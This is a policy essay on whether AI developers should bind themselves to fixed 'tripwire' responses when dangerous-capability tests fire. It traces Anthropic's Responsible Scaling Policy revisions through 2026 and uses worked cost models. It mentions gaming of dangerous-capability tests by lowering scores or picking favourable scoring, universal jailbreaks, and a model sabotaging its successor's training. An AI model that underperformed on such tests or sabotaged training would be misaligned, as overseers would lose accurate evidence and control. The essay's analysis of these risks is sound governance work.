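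Who bears the burden of proof also affects how hard developers try to measure. A developer gains nothing by paying for a larger trial if regulators must show danger, because a vague result suits it. If the developer must show safety instead, a narrower interval can free its model from restrictions. The laboratory trial could have freed mid-2025 models under a threshold of threefold uplift, and a trial with several times as many people might have done so under a lower threshold. Under either rule, an outsider still has to check the testing.

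This approach restricts some models that are harmless, and how much that matters depends on how burdensome the safeguards are. Anthropic found the burden of its 2025 safeguards reasonable, but a rule that withheld a whole model on the same evidence would be far more restrictive. "Rule out" can also become as vague as "significantly help", since nobody can exclude every possible danger. A workable rule needs a stated level of confidence, such as 95%.

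The rule may also stop distinguishing between models. Once every new model scores high on the quick tests, developers can no longer use those tests to rule out the danger, and the safeguard becomes a permanent requirement for all new models. That may be acceptable for filters on biology questions. For a costly safeguard, developers would need a realistic way to earn an exemption, and at present they would have to run a trial that may finish after the model is out of date.

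Finally, a precautionary decision does little to persuade anyone else. Anthropic had hoped its thresholds would help convince other companies and governments to act too. But it reports that its uncertainty left it with a weak public case, which was one reason it rewrote the policy. A company can reasonably restrict its own model because it isn't sure the model is safe, but rivals looking at the same evidence can reasonably point out that nobody has shown any danger.

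### Using a buffer against measurement error

A buffer can also allow for measurement error, but a large error needs a large buffer. If the level of concern is 40 hours, a company would have to act at about 7 hours to cover the roughly sixfold gap between METR's readings of 11.3 and 71 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had passed the 7-hour mark by March 2026.

The price of a buffer is an earlier response. If time horizons grow sixfold in nine months, a buffer of factor b brings the response forward by

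$$9 \times \frac{\log b}{\log 6} \text{ months}$$

A twofold buffer therefore means a delay of about three and a half months, and a sixfold buffer means nine. The shorter delay may be acceptable if the company will need the safeguard soon anyway. Nine months is a long time to withhold a leading model because of a measurement problem, so paying for better tests would often make more sense.

Buffers also help with changes after release. The Frontier Model Forum notes that people keep finding better ways to prompt models and connect them to tools, so an ability that nobody could draw out at launch may be accessible months later. It suggests leaving room for such improvements, or treating each test result as valid only for a limited time.

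A company can set the size of a safety buffer only if it knows roughly how the test score relates to the danger. If the threshold is a time horizon, the company can halve it and estimate how much earlier it would respond. On a virology quiz, nobody knows whether the worrying level of capability is ten points above the expert score or far beyond anything the quiz can measure, so a company that lowers its threshold can't tell how much safety that adds.

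## What a commitment buys and what it costs

A developer with imperfect tests still has to choose between responding to every alarm and judging each one individually. Economists call this the choice between rules and discretion, and have debated it mainly in connection with central banks.

One objection to tripwires is that a promise can only take away good options. If withholding a dangerous model is right, a company that has promised nothing can still withhold it, and it also remains free to release a model that turns out to be safe. The economist Stanley Fischer wrote in 1988 that a similar objection had weakened the general case for monetary rules until 1977, since a central bank with discretion could adopt any desirable policy without a rule.

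### Why a good plan may not survive

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that people act beforehand on what they expect a policymaker to do later. In one of their examples, the government would prefer that nobody built houses on a flood plain, but once houses are there, its best choice is to pay for dams and levees. People who know this build the houses, and the government pays. If the government could bind itself not to protect the area, and people believed it, they would live somewhere else.

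This is time inconsistency: a plan that is best beforehand may not be the one its author wants to follow when the moment comes. Let x be what people do in advance, π the policy they expect, and S(x, π) the benefit to society. In a simplified version of Kydland and Prescott's two-period problem, the best policy satisfies

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial \pi} + \frac{\partial S}{\partial x}\,\frac{dx}{d\pi} = 0 \;\;\text{(chosen in advance)} \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial S}{\partial \pi} = 0 \;\;\text{(chosen at the time)}$$

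The extra term on the left is the effect of the expected policy on what people do beforehand. A policymaker who waits to choose leaves that term out, because by then the houses have either been built or not. The two choices agree only if the expected policy doesn't influence people's behaviour or if changes in that behaviour don't affect society.

Kydland and Prescott's policymaker takes the whole future into account, so short-sightedness isn't the cause. The background paper for their Nobel prize, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), adds that the problem doesn't depend on unforeseen events or on a conflict between what the government and its citizens want. Even a well-meaning government that announces the best plan won't be credible if everyone can see that it will later prefer something else.

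For an AI company, x is the work that staff put into safeguards and π is the pause they expect if the safeguards aren't ready. That expected pause is the forcing function from the case for tripwires. Without it, the safeguards may be so far from ready when a dangerous model arrives that a pause would last a year instead of a week, and going ahead may look like the sensible choice. If staff believe the commitment, it does most of its good before any model reaches the threshold, when a company with discretion has nothing to decide. The old objection about discretion overlooks this early benefit.

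Governments may face a more direct form of the flood-plain problem, in which people build on a flood plain because they expect the state to protect them later. Once hospitals and businesses depend on a model, withdrawing it does far more harm than refusing it before launch. A developer that expects this harm to deter officials has a reason to release early and widely.

Much of the worry about AI companies is about a simpler problem, a conflict of interest. A company bears nearly all the cost of a pause but only part of the damage from a dangerous release, so it may decide badly even if nobody's expectations matter. Time inconsistency, the problem Kydland and Prescott describe, can arise without a conflict of interest. Both problems are reasons to limit discretion. A government could reduce the conflict of interest by giving the decision to someone else, but that person would still face time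 inconsistency.

### The value of deciding later

Keeping a choice open, on the other hand, has value when information will arrive. *Quasi-option value*, an OECD chapter on cost-benefit analysis, gives three conditions for this: the outcome is uncertain, at least one choice is irreversible, and the decision-maker learns something by waiting.

Its example is a forest that a government could preserve or turn into farmland. If the forest later proves very valuable, say because of genetic information in its plants, preserving it throughout is worth 320, and preserving it for now but farming it later is worth 140. If it proves ordinary, those choices are worth 60 and 140. A government that waits to decide can pick the better option in each case, which is worth 320 or 140. If the two cases are equally likely, waiting is worth 230 on average. A promise to preserve the forest for ever is worth 190,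 because the government would have to keep an ordinary forest when farmland would be worth more.

Sarma and colleagues make a similar case against tripwires, as they expect officials to know more about the right response when the time comes. But a tripwire already waits for one piece of information, the test result, unlike a promise to preserve the forest whatever happens. Committing to a tripwire gives up only the chance to act on what people learn from other sources, and the size of that loss depends on how informative those sources are.

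Not every open choice has this value. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of when firms should adopt AI, cites earlier management research for three conditions a real option must meet: a credible right to act, a limited loss if things go badly, and a meaningful decision later. A tracking framework that gives no official the power or the duty to decide fails at least the last condition. If a dangerous model is already in use during the wait, the loss may not be limited either.

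The OECD points out that in climate policy, both acting and waiting can close off options. Money spent on controls can't be recovered, which is sometimes given as a reason to postpone them while the science improves, but warming during the delay may be irreversible too. A company that withholds an AI model this month can usually release it next month, but nobody can recall model weights once the public has copied them. In that case option value favours withholding the model, which is what a tripwire would require.

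*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) shows that a regulator can sometimes set a binding limit and still revise it as evidence comes in. In the paper's model, a firm irreversibly scales up a technology, and people learn about its dangers both through wider use and as time passes. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator but may care too little about harm to others. The best worst-case protection is an adaptive speed limit, a hard cap on how far the firm may go in each period, which the regulator resets as information arrives.

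At every date, the cap is the level the regulator would choose if it ran the technology itself, so the regulator never has a reason to abandon it. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, with a finite number of technology levels, no other rule gives the same worst-case protection and also has this property. A strict limit therefore need not be fixed years in advance. The proof assumes that the regulator acts in society's interests and can enforce the cap perfectly on a single firm. A company that sets its own cap doesn't fit that description, so the result gives little support to voluntary discretion.

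### A worked example with invented numbers

The two principles conflict, and a simple model with invented numbers shows what determines which one to follow. In it, a new AI model has a dangerous capability with probability 0.2. The test detects the capability 90% of the time when it is present and raises a false alarm 15% of the time when it isn't. Responding carries a loss of 1, and a danger that nobody responds to carries a loss of 10.

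Under a rule, the company responds to every alarm, whereas under discretion reviewers look at each one first. Suppose to begin with that the reviewers are very good and dismiss two thirds of false alarms and no true ones.

| What happens | Probability | Cost under the rule | Average cost under review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger present, alarm | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | 1 | 1 |
| Danger present, no alarm | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | 10 | 10 |
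| No danger, false alarm | 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.12 | 1 | 1/3 |
| No danger, no alarm | 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.68 | 0 | 0 |
| **Expected cost** | | **0.50** | **0.42** |

The excellent reviewers save 0.08. Without a test, the company's best policy would be to respond every time, at a cost of 1.00, so having a test saves far more than choosing between the rule and the review.

Now suppose the reviewers also wrongly dismiss a share b of true alarms. Each such mistake costs 10 instead of 1, and true alarms have a probability of 0.18, so the expected cost of review becomes

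$$0.42 + 0.18 \times (10 - 1) \times b = 0.42 + 1.62b$$

Review and the rule lead to equal losses when 1.62b = 0.08, or b ≈ 5%. If reviewers dismiss more than about one true alarm in twenty, the rule is better, even though it responds to every false alarm.

The same calculation shows how good the reviewers' extra evidence has to be. Dismissing all false alarms would reduce expected losses by 0.12, and dismissing all true ones would increase them by 1.62. Review therefore helps only if the reviewers are more than 1.62/0.12 = 13.5 times as likely to dismiss a false alarm as a true one. A committee meeting before a launch date seems unlikely to do that well in the grey zone, given that an eight-week laboratory trial couldn't establish whether AI doubled a novice's chance of success.

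The reviewers also have to want to judge alarms correctly. After an alarm, the chance that the danger is real is 0.18/0.30, or 60%, so ignoring the alarm causes an expected harm of 6. A company that would bear less than a sixth of that harm itself saves money by dismissing every alarm, so b becomes 100%.

At lower stakes, where an unanswered danger causes a loss of 3, the rule's loss is 0.36 and the excellent reviewers' loss is 0.28. Wrongly dismissing a true alarm now adds only 2, so the break-even miss rate rises to 0.08/0.36, or about 22%. Reviewers who miss one true alarm in ten would therefore do clearly better than the rule, although they would do clearly worse at the higher stakes.

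The rule may also affect the test. Return to a danger that costs 10, and suppose that testers report less when an alarm automatically has harsh consequences. Detection falls to 80% under the rule but stays at 90% under review. The rule now costs

$$0.2 \times (0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 10) + 0.12 = 0.68$$

and break-even is 0.26/1.62, or about 16%. If reluctant testers also raised fewer false alarms, say 10% instead of 15%, that would bring the rule's cost down only to 0.64. Losing a tenth of the true alarms before anyone hears of them does more harm than all the false alarms together.

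Neither set responses nor continuing assessment is better in general. The choice depends on the stakes, the quality of the review, and whether a rule would distort the measurement it relies on. For weapons advice, the stakes are very high and reviewers have little further evidence, and both of these favour a rule. Whether the risk of distortion outweighs them depends largely on who runs the tests.

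### Goodhart's law

Economists call this kind of corruption Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes his original wording, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) explains that the law concerns genuine patterns that depend on the institutions in place when people collected the data.

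When nothing depends on a model's score on a virology quiz, a high score probably means that the model knows a lot of virology. The score could become less reliable if a high one blocks a release, because the developer has several ways to lower it without making the model safer. It could train the model to do badly on questions of that type, put less effort into getting the model's best performance, or choose the more favourable of two defensible scoring methods. METR's three readings of GPT-5.6 Sol show how much difference the choice of method can make. None of this requires fraud. A tester who knows that an alarm will delay the company by months may ask for one more check before raising it, and Anthropic staff have described this kind of pressure on the company's own risk assessments.

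The people enforcing a target can come under pressure too. According to *Goodhart's law* (2018), a blog post that seems to reproduce Goodhart's own later account, authorities that have set a target often want to show that it is met, so they may overlook manipulation. An AI regulator that has told the public no dangerous model will be released would have some reason not to look closely at a reassuring test.

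Indicators remain under some pressure even without a fixed response. Developers advertise high scores on coding and mathematics, so those measures tend to overstate models' abilities even when no rule depends on them. Tracking probably protects tests of dangerous capabilities better, since few companies want to advertise that their model is good at making weapons. But an informal expectation that officials will react can distort these tests too, if the developer thinks a bad result would harm it.

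### Losing credibility

False alarms can make people stop believing in a rule, which then loses most of its value. In the worked example, the probability of an alarm is 0.30 and the probability of a false alarm is 0.12, so 40% of alarms are false. A company that tested five models a year would respond to a false alarm about once every 20 months. Staff and customers may tolerate that if the response is extra filters on biology questions, but probably not if it is a delayed launch. If lost trust also adds 1 to the loss from each response to a false alarm, the break-even point for review doubles to about 10%.

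Abandoning a rule when it starts to constrain you is probably worse. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people had relied on the promises Anthropic withdrew in February 2026, and that withdrawing them made later trust and coordination harder between companies and with governments. He doesn't think a company should keep a foolish promise just because it made it, and he thinks announcing the change early is much better than quietly breaking the promise on the day of a release. But he thinks a company still has to answer for making a promise it was always going to break, even if breaking it is right.

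This suggests that voluntary tripwires will hold best for modest safeguards and worst for the long pauses that matter most in an emergency. A company will usually keep a public promise if breaking it would do the company more harm than keeping it. To avoid embarrassment, it may well accept a few weeks' delay or pay for better filters, but it is unlikely to pause for two years while competitors carry on. If it promises both safeguards and pauses in one document and then refuses to pause, people may stop believing its promises about safeguards too.

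### What the example leaves out

The worked example has one company, one decision and one size of response. Competitors could move break-even in either direction. If a rival releases a similar model anyway and responding prevents only half the harm, dismissing a true alarm adds 4 to the cost instead of 9, and break-even rises from about 5% to 11%. If the company's pause persuades rivals to pause too, dismissing a true alarm also loses that benefit, and break-even falls.

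The case for the rule is stronger when harm is irreversible. If an unanswered danger does 100 units of harm instead of 10, reviewers do better than the rule only if they wrongly dismiss fewer than about one true alarm in 220. A large enough loss also makes an average a poor guide, because a society that suffers it can't make up for it with smaller losses in other years. Slow reviews are risky for the same reason. If a real danger does even 4.4% of its damage while good reviewers deliberate, that damage cancels the 0.08 reduction in losses from their review.

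When responses can vary in size, it helps to be able to match the response to the evidence. For example, a partial safeguard might cost 0.5 and prevent 80% of the harm. If there is a 60% chance of real danger after an alarm, the expected cost of using this safeguard is 0.5 plus 0.6 times the remaining harm. At stakes of 10 the total is 1.7, so the full response, which costs 1, is better. At stakes of 3 the total is 0.86, so the partial safeguard is better. Reviewers could choose between the two responses, but a rule could also specify in advance when to use each.

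*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) presents a fuller model, in which the harm is a permanent loss of human control over AI and a regulator can slow a developer down by varying amounts. The regulator promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling and to delay no new capability by more than a year, since a rival would catch up in about that time. The figures come mostly from judgements, rather than measurements, by the AI Futures Project, which has published proposals for pacing AI development.

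In Gan's scenario, development takes 18 months at full speed, so with the permitted delay it may take 30. Without protection, the final model's risk would be about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve it nearly six times. If the company puts all its computing power into safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, or about 17 months in total. The regulator can therefore keep both promises only if safety research is at least 17/30, or 57%, as productive as the scenario assumes. The actual minimum is higher, because the company also needs computing power to develop the model.

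Nobody has measured how productive safety research is in these terms, and the regulator has to write the rules before finding out. Gan argues that each rule fixes one outcome and lets another vary with how the research goes. A risk ceiling limits the danger, but the delay may last years if safety research goes badly. A rule that fixes how a company divides its computing power makes the timing predictable but leaves the danger uncertain. If-then commitments resemble the ceiling, since the company holds the model back until the safeguards are ready. A company that signs one agrees to a delay of unknown length, and may learn how long it is only when it has a finished model to release.

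## How Anthropic adopted and then dropped its pause commitment

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy began as a tripwire policy. Its central promise, in force from September 2023 to February 2026, was that the company would pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Anthropic still publishes capability thresholds, but it now promises to delay only in a few situations that depend on its competitors.

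### The promise of 2023

Anthropic sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 required more protection against misuse and theft than ASL-2, and a model needed it after passing certain thresholds, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes Anthropic's commitment to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

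Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, since it was hard to say what safeguards models several generations away would need. It had therefore promised to wait for safeguards it hadn't yet described, and nobody could estimate how long the wait might be.

The promise also had an escape clause. In 2023 it applied only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and it required Anthropic to consult governments first. Version 2.0, in October 2024, widened it to cover ordinary competition. If another developer had passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards on the grounds that this would add little to the total risk, which was also the reasoning behind the 2026 rewrite. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge how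 high the total risk was and press the US government to regulate.

### Revisions before the rewrite

Version 2.0 changed much more than the escape clause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) lists the earlier revisions and the reasons for them.

| Rule in 2023 | Rule from October 2024 | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| A model able to replicate itself autonomously needs stricter safeguards | Such a model needs more testing, and the company speeds up its preparations | At the level first chosen, the ability didn't call for ASL-3 |
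| Tests chosen in advance show whether a model has crossed a threshold | The company must make a positive case that the model is far enough below it | Fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious |
| Full reassessment after three months of improvements to a trained model | After six months | Frequent rounds left too little time to improve the tests |
| A sixfold buffer between the trigger and the level of concern | An informal estimate of what further progress would add | Testing was too immature to justify an exact figure |

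The change in the first row turned a tripwire into a reassessment trigger. It is good evidence for Sarma and colleagues' premise that people struggle to choose the right level in advance, because within 13 months Anthropic had decided that one of its original levels didn't warrant the response attached to it. If Anthropic had kept the rule, it might have spent heavily on safeguards the company no longer thought such a model needed.

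Some revisions extended the policy rather than loosening it. Anthropic added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and in March 2025 another for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. But that month it also dropped a commitment to define the tests for each level by the time it had models at the level below. It kept its main promise throughout these changes, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still describes a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable.

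### The tripwire that worked

In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help a novice make a weapon. That uncertainty was sufficient to trigger the safeguards under the October 2024 revision, which required the company to argue that a model was far enough below the threshold.

The main defence against misuse was a set of classifiers that check what users ask and what the model answers. Anthropic reports that it could introduce the ASL-3 safeguards on its own and at reasonable cost. Because the safeguards were ready, the commitment did not require a pause.

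On 14 May, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard that it was about to apply. The standard had already excluded insiders who were both highly sophisticated and working for a state. It now excluded any insider who was sophisticated or working for a state. Anthropic argued that the biological threat came from large numbers of people reaching an unguarded model. It considered this more likely to result from a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards on almost any request, than from theft by one of the few employees able to steal the model.

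This argument is reasonable and may well have been the real reason. But when a company revises a standard just before it applies, outsiders can't easily tell whether the company found the standard too broad or found that it couldn't meet it. An outside body with the power to approve such changes would have made the revision much easier to trust.

### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February, sets out two lists of safeguards for each threshold. The first covers what the company plans to do regardless of what other developers do. The second covers measures that Anthropic thinks every leading developer would have to take to keep catastrophic risk low, and the company says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

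The two lists can differ widely. One threshold concerns models that could significantly help expert-backed teams make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. Anthropic recommends that developers of such models make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers are unlikely to steal the model or reliably get past its safeguards. For its own models, it plans protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to a wider range of uses, along with policy advice for governments. The old policy would have required Anthropic to bring the risk down to an acceptable level before continuing. Now it publicly describes any gap between the lists and may continue.

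Some promises to delay remain in an appendix. The first two below apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its significant lead |
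| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To match their overall level of safety, and delay until it does |
| A competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could afford | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |
| A competitor is close and has weak safeguards | Nothing specific |

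The last row isn't in Anthropic's list, but it follows from the others and is the situation people usually have in mind when they worry about a race. The first promise also weakens as a rival catches up, so it would give way at about the time commercial pressure was greatest. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap and regular Risk Reports in place of the general promise. The Roadmap lists public goals, such as keeping central records of all critical AI development and having AI search them for security threats. Anthropic calls these goals non-binding and grades its own progress, but says it will try not to weaken goals merely because it has failed to reach them.

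Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. In it, the company describes its models' capabilities, the ways they might cause harm and the safeguards in place, and must explain why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on competitors creating similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board, must approve it too.

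External review is required only if a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers couldn't judge the report's conclusions. Anthropic decides whether both conditions are met. In February it said its models did not yet require external review, although it was already running trials.

Most of this is a tracking framework, and in some ways a better one than Sarma and colleagues proposed. Each report has a deadline and an official who must sign it, and RAND's table includes neither.

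### Karnofsky's reasons

Karnofsky led the revision at Anthropic and defended it in a post, little more than a year after he had promoted if-then commitments in his Carnegie papers. His change of mind carries some weight because he knew the case for tripwires as well as anyone and had seen one operate from inside a company. But he also had a financial interest in the outcome and now worked for the company that the promise restricted.

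One of his arguments is that if crossing a threshold means an indefinite pause, the people who assess the model are under pressure to find that it hasn't crossed. A company that could admit a crossing without having to pause might give a more honest account of the danger. The worked example involved the same distortion, with harsh automatic consequences leading testers to report less. Anthropic mentions a similar temptation in setting the required safeguards. It could have defined the still-unspecified ASL-4 and ASL-5 safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

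Nobody outside the company can measure how strong this pressure was. At the one well-known crossing, in May 2025, the evidence was unclear and Anthropic still chose caution. But the response to that crossing was manageable, and Karnofsky is worried about later ones. An independent judge would relieve much of the pressure and keep the fixed response.

He also argued that the later safeguards were out of reach. According to a RAND study that Anthropic cites, the highest standard for protecting model weights, meant to stop the most capable states, is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. A company that had promised this level of protection would have to pause until governments helped it, perhaps for years.

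Supporters of the original policy can reply that a tripwire should work this way. If nobody can make a model safe, the promise means not building it, which is presumably why people who feared such models valued the promise. The difficulty of the safeguards explains why Anthropic found the promise too burdensome, but it doesn't make the models any safer.

### Would a lone pause help?

Karnofsky expected a pause by one company to have little public effect. Anthropic argues that if one developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful developer will lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation has not yet arisen, so nobody has direct evidence of what a pause by one company would achieve.

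Some invented numbers show what the argument depends on. Suppose four companies are building similar models, and each has an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. If one of them stops, the chance of at least one catastrophe falls from

$$1-(1-0.05)^4 \approx 18.5\% \qquad \text{to} \qquad 1-(1-0.05)^3 \approx 14.3\%$$

The pause removes more than a fifth of the total risk. That benefit would disappear if the company's absence raised the risk posed by each of the other three companies from 5% to about 6.6%, for instance because they sped up or lost access to its safety research. That is possible, but it would be a large effect for one company to have on all its rivals, so the argument from competition is weaker here than it first seems.

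The competition argument is much stronger for weapons advice, where the chances of harm from each company's model are not independent, because a person can try another model if one refuses. If three rivals offer equally good advice with weak filters, a fourth company that withholds its model prevents almost no harm. The argument therefore works fairly well for misuse of widely available abilities and rather badly for accidents inside a company, such as a model sabotaging the training of its successor. Version 3.0 sets separate thresholds for these threats, but Anthropic gives the same general reason for not committing itself on any of them.

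### What the old policy achieved

Anthropic's account of the old policy is more favourable than its decision to drop the pause commitment might suggest. In 2023 it hoped the policy would have four effects, and in February 2026 it assessed each of them.

| Hoped-for effect | Anthropic's judgement |
|---|---|
| Staff would treat safeguards as a condition of launching or training a model | This worked, and led to increasingly accurate classifiers |
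| Other companies would adopt similar policies, which might then shape laws | This largely worked: OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months, and California, New York and the EU later required published frameworks |
| Crossing a threshold would help persuade others to act | This mostly failed, because the evidence was too ambiguous |
| Governments would help with the hardest safeguards by the time companies needed them | This has not happened, as US politics has moved towards competitiveness and growth |

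Karnofsky and Anthropic both give the policy most credit for defences against jailbreaks. GovAI, whose verdict on the rewrite was mixed, also says such frameworks provided a foundation for the laws. It is hard to know how much would have happened anyway, since a company selling a chatbot has ordinary reasons to stop it from giving weapons advice. But Anthropic names specific work it did to comply, which is better evidence than a general impression that the policy helped.

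Anthropic or its competitors could achieve the two successes by acting alone, but the two efforts that failed required persuading governments or rivals. The classifiers also suggest that a tripwire is most useful for forcing work on a safeguard like this one, which was difficult enough that the company might have put it off but which a determined team could build in time.

Karnofsky concluded that ambitious but achievable goals lead to more work than demands nobody can meet, and the Roadmap is based on this idea. Anthropic has met at least one of the Roadmap's goals. In February 2026 it set out to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological filters that would match the combined efforts of the hundreds of people in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding weaknesses. It had only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed by 1 January 2027. According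 to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it finished on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run between April and September.

A public goal can evidently produce safety work even without the threat of a pause. But Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result itself, and the work didn't require it to give up a product. It isn't yet clear from the Roadmap what the company does when a goal conflicts with a launch, which is the situation the tripwire was meant for.

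### The case against the change

Mowshowitz and Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, were among the critics on the forum. The sharpest objection there is that other people had relied on Anthropic's promise to pause. Someone might have joined the company because of it, or a legislator might have thought a strict law less urgent. They can't go back and decide differently, and a rival considering a joint pause now has reason to doubt that Anthropic would keep its side of the agreement.

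Anthropic can answer that it always called the policy a living document, and that careful readers could see from the escape clause since 2024 that competition might change its behaviour. It also dropped the promise before reaching the levels where it would have been hardest to keep, which even Mowshowitz thinks is better than breaking it on the day of a release. These points weaken the charge of deception, but the commitment was still lost. Readers could expect the tests and safeguards in a living document to change and still assume that the commitment to stop would remain.

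The critics' other main argument is that the change returns discretion to Anthropic, which has a conflict of interest. Under version 3.0, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether Anthropic's risk assessment is adequate and whether development continues. They also propose changes to the policy, and the board approves those changes after consulting the trust. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.7 trillion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest* reports Habryka's concern that public ownership could increase the pressure on Anthropic to keep its competitive advantage.

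Nathan Calvin, an advocate for AI regulation, listed the rewrite among reasons to doubt what Anthropic stands for. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, reports Calvin's complaint that the company abandoned unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it can't give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied with a list of sacrifices the company had made for safety or policy reasons, including very aggressive biological filters and a delay to its Mythos model. Mowshowitz accepts that these sacrifices were substantial.

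Amodei's list is decent evidence that a company with discretion sometimes uses it well. But the complaint about commitments still stands, because regulators, rivals and employees can't plan around decisions that Anthropic may or may not make next year.

Later revisions strengthened the policy in some ways and weakened it in others. Version 3.1, in April, added that Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing even in situations outside its list. Later that month, version 3.2 let the trust request external reviews and approve the choice of reviewers, which gave some control to people other than the executives. By version 3.4, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* promised completely unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees, rather than to all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic explained that some information was too sensitive to share more widely in a growing company. Critics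 are concerned about who can object from inside the company, and this change makes that group smaller.

### A threshold that kept moving

The threshold for automated AI research was the first serious test of the new arrangement, and Anthropic struggled to define it. In version 3.0, a model would cross the threshold if it could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. By April, Anthropic would consider it crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress had doubled, plausibly because of automation.

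Doubling progress is a much higher bar than doubling researchers' output. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, so that effective scale grows

$$3 \times 3 = 9 \text{ times in a normal year, and } 9^2 = 81 \text{ times at double the pace}$$

On 8 July, Anthropic also decided, in version 3.4, that AI tools would not meet the threshold if they made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be but the overall pace was steady or falling because other sources of progress were drying up. It reasoned that the threshold should mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and a steady pace might simply continue. It admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

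Anthropic made the revision a week before 15 July. METR later found it plausible that the company's models had crossed the threshold by that date. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the revision among the changes since the previous report, and nothing suggests that the company made it to avoid a crossing. Even so, Anthropic has now twice redefined a requirement shortly before it might have applied, in May 2025 and July 2026. Outsiders can see each change because Anthropic publishes it, but publication gives them no way to stop it.

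The estimates were also very close to the threshold. According to Zinner, Anthropic put the acceleration below a factor of 2 in August, while METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the report. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by July. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that including recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Outsiders who see only released models would therefore tend to underestimate the acceleration.

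### What followed the crossing

When Anthropic declared in November that it had met the threshold, its policy called for the measures on the company's own list, including security research, monitoring of its internal AI development and systematic tests of its models' alignment, but not a general pause. Meeting the threshold also made external review compulsory for heavily redacted Risk Reports on such models and triggered the promises about competitors. Anthropic said it was "evaluating the implications".

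Anthropic's promise for when it is far ahead has probably had little effect, because Amodei describes the leading American companies as often only a few months apart. Under version 2.2, crossing a threshold for dramatic acceleration would have required a set of stronger safeguards. Anthropic might not have had these ready, in which case it would have had to stop or publicly invoke the escape clause.

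Anthropic did slow down somewhat of its own accord. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company delayed the pre-training (the first main stage of training) of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Amodei said that no incident had prompted this and that the company wanted to meet a higher standard of safety and security. Together with Anthropic's pauses of the previous summer, the delay is fair evidence that a company will sometimes wait without a binding rule. But a company that delays voluntarily also decides how long to wait, and six weeks is a much smaller step than the open-ended pause that the old policy could have required.

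The external reviews show how far outsiders can check such decisions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined another part of the August report on behalf of METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed their review, but it removed nothing, and they changed none of their conclusions.

The research on acceleration was more sensitive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive private data. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes the work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details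 were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

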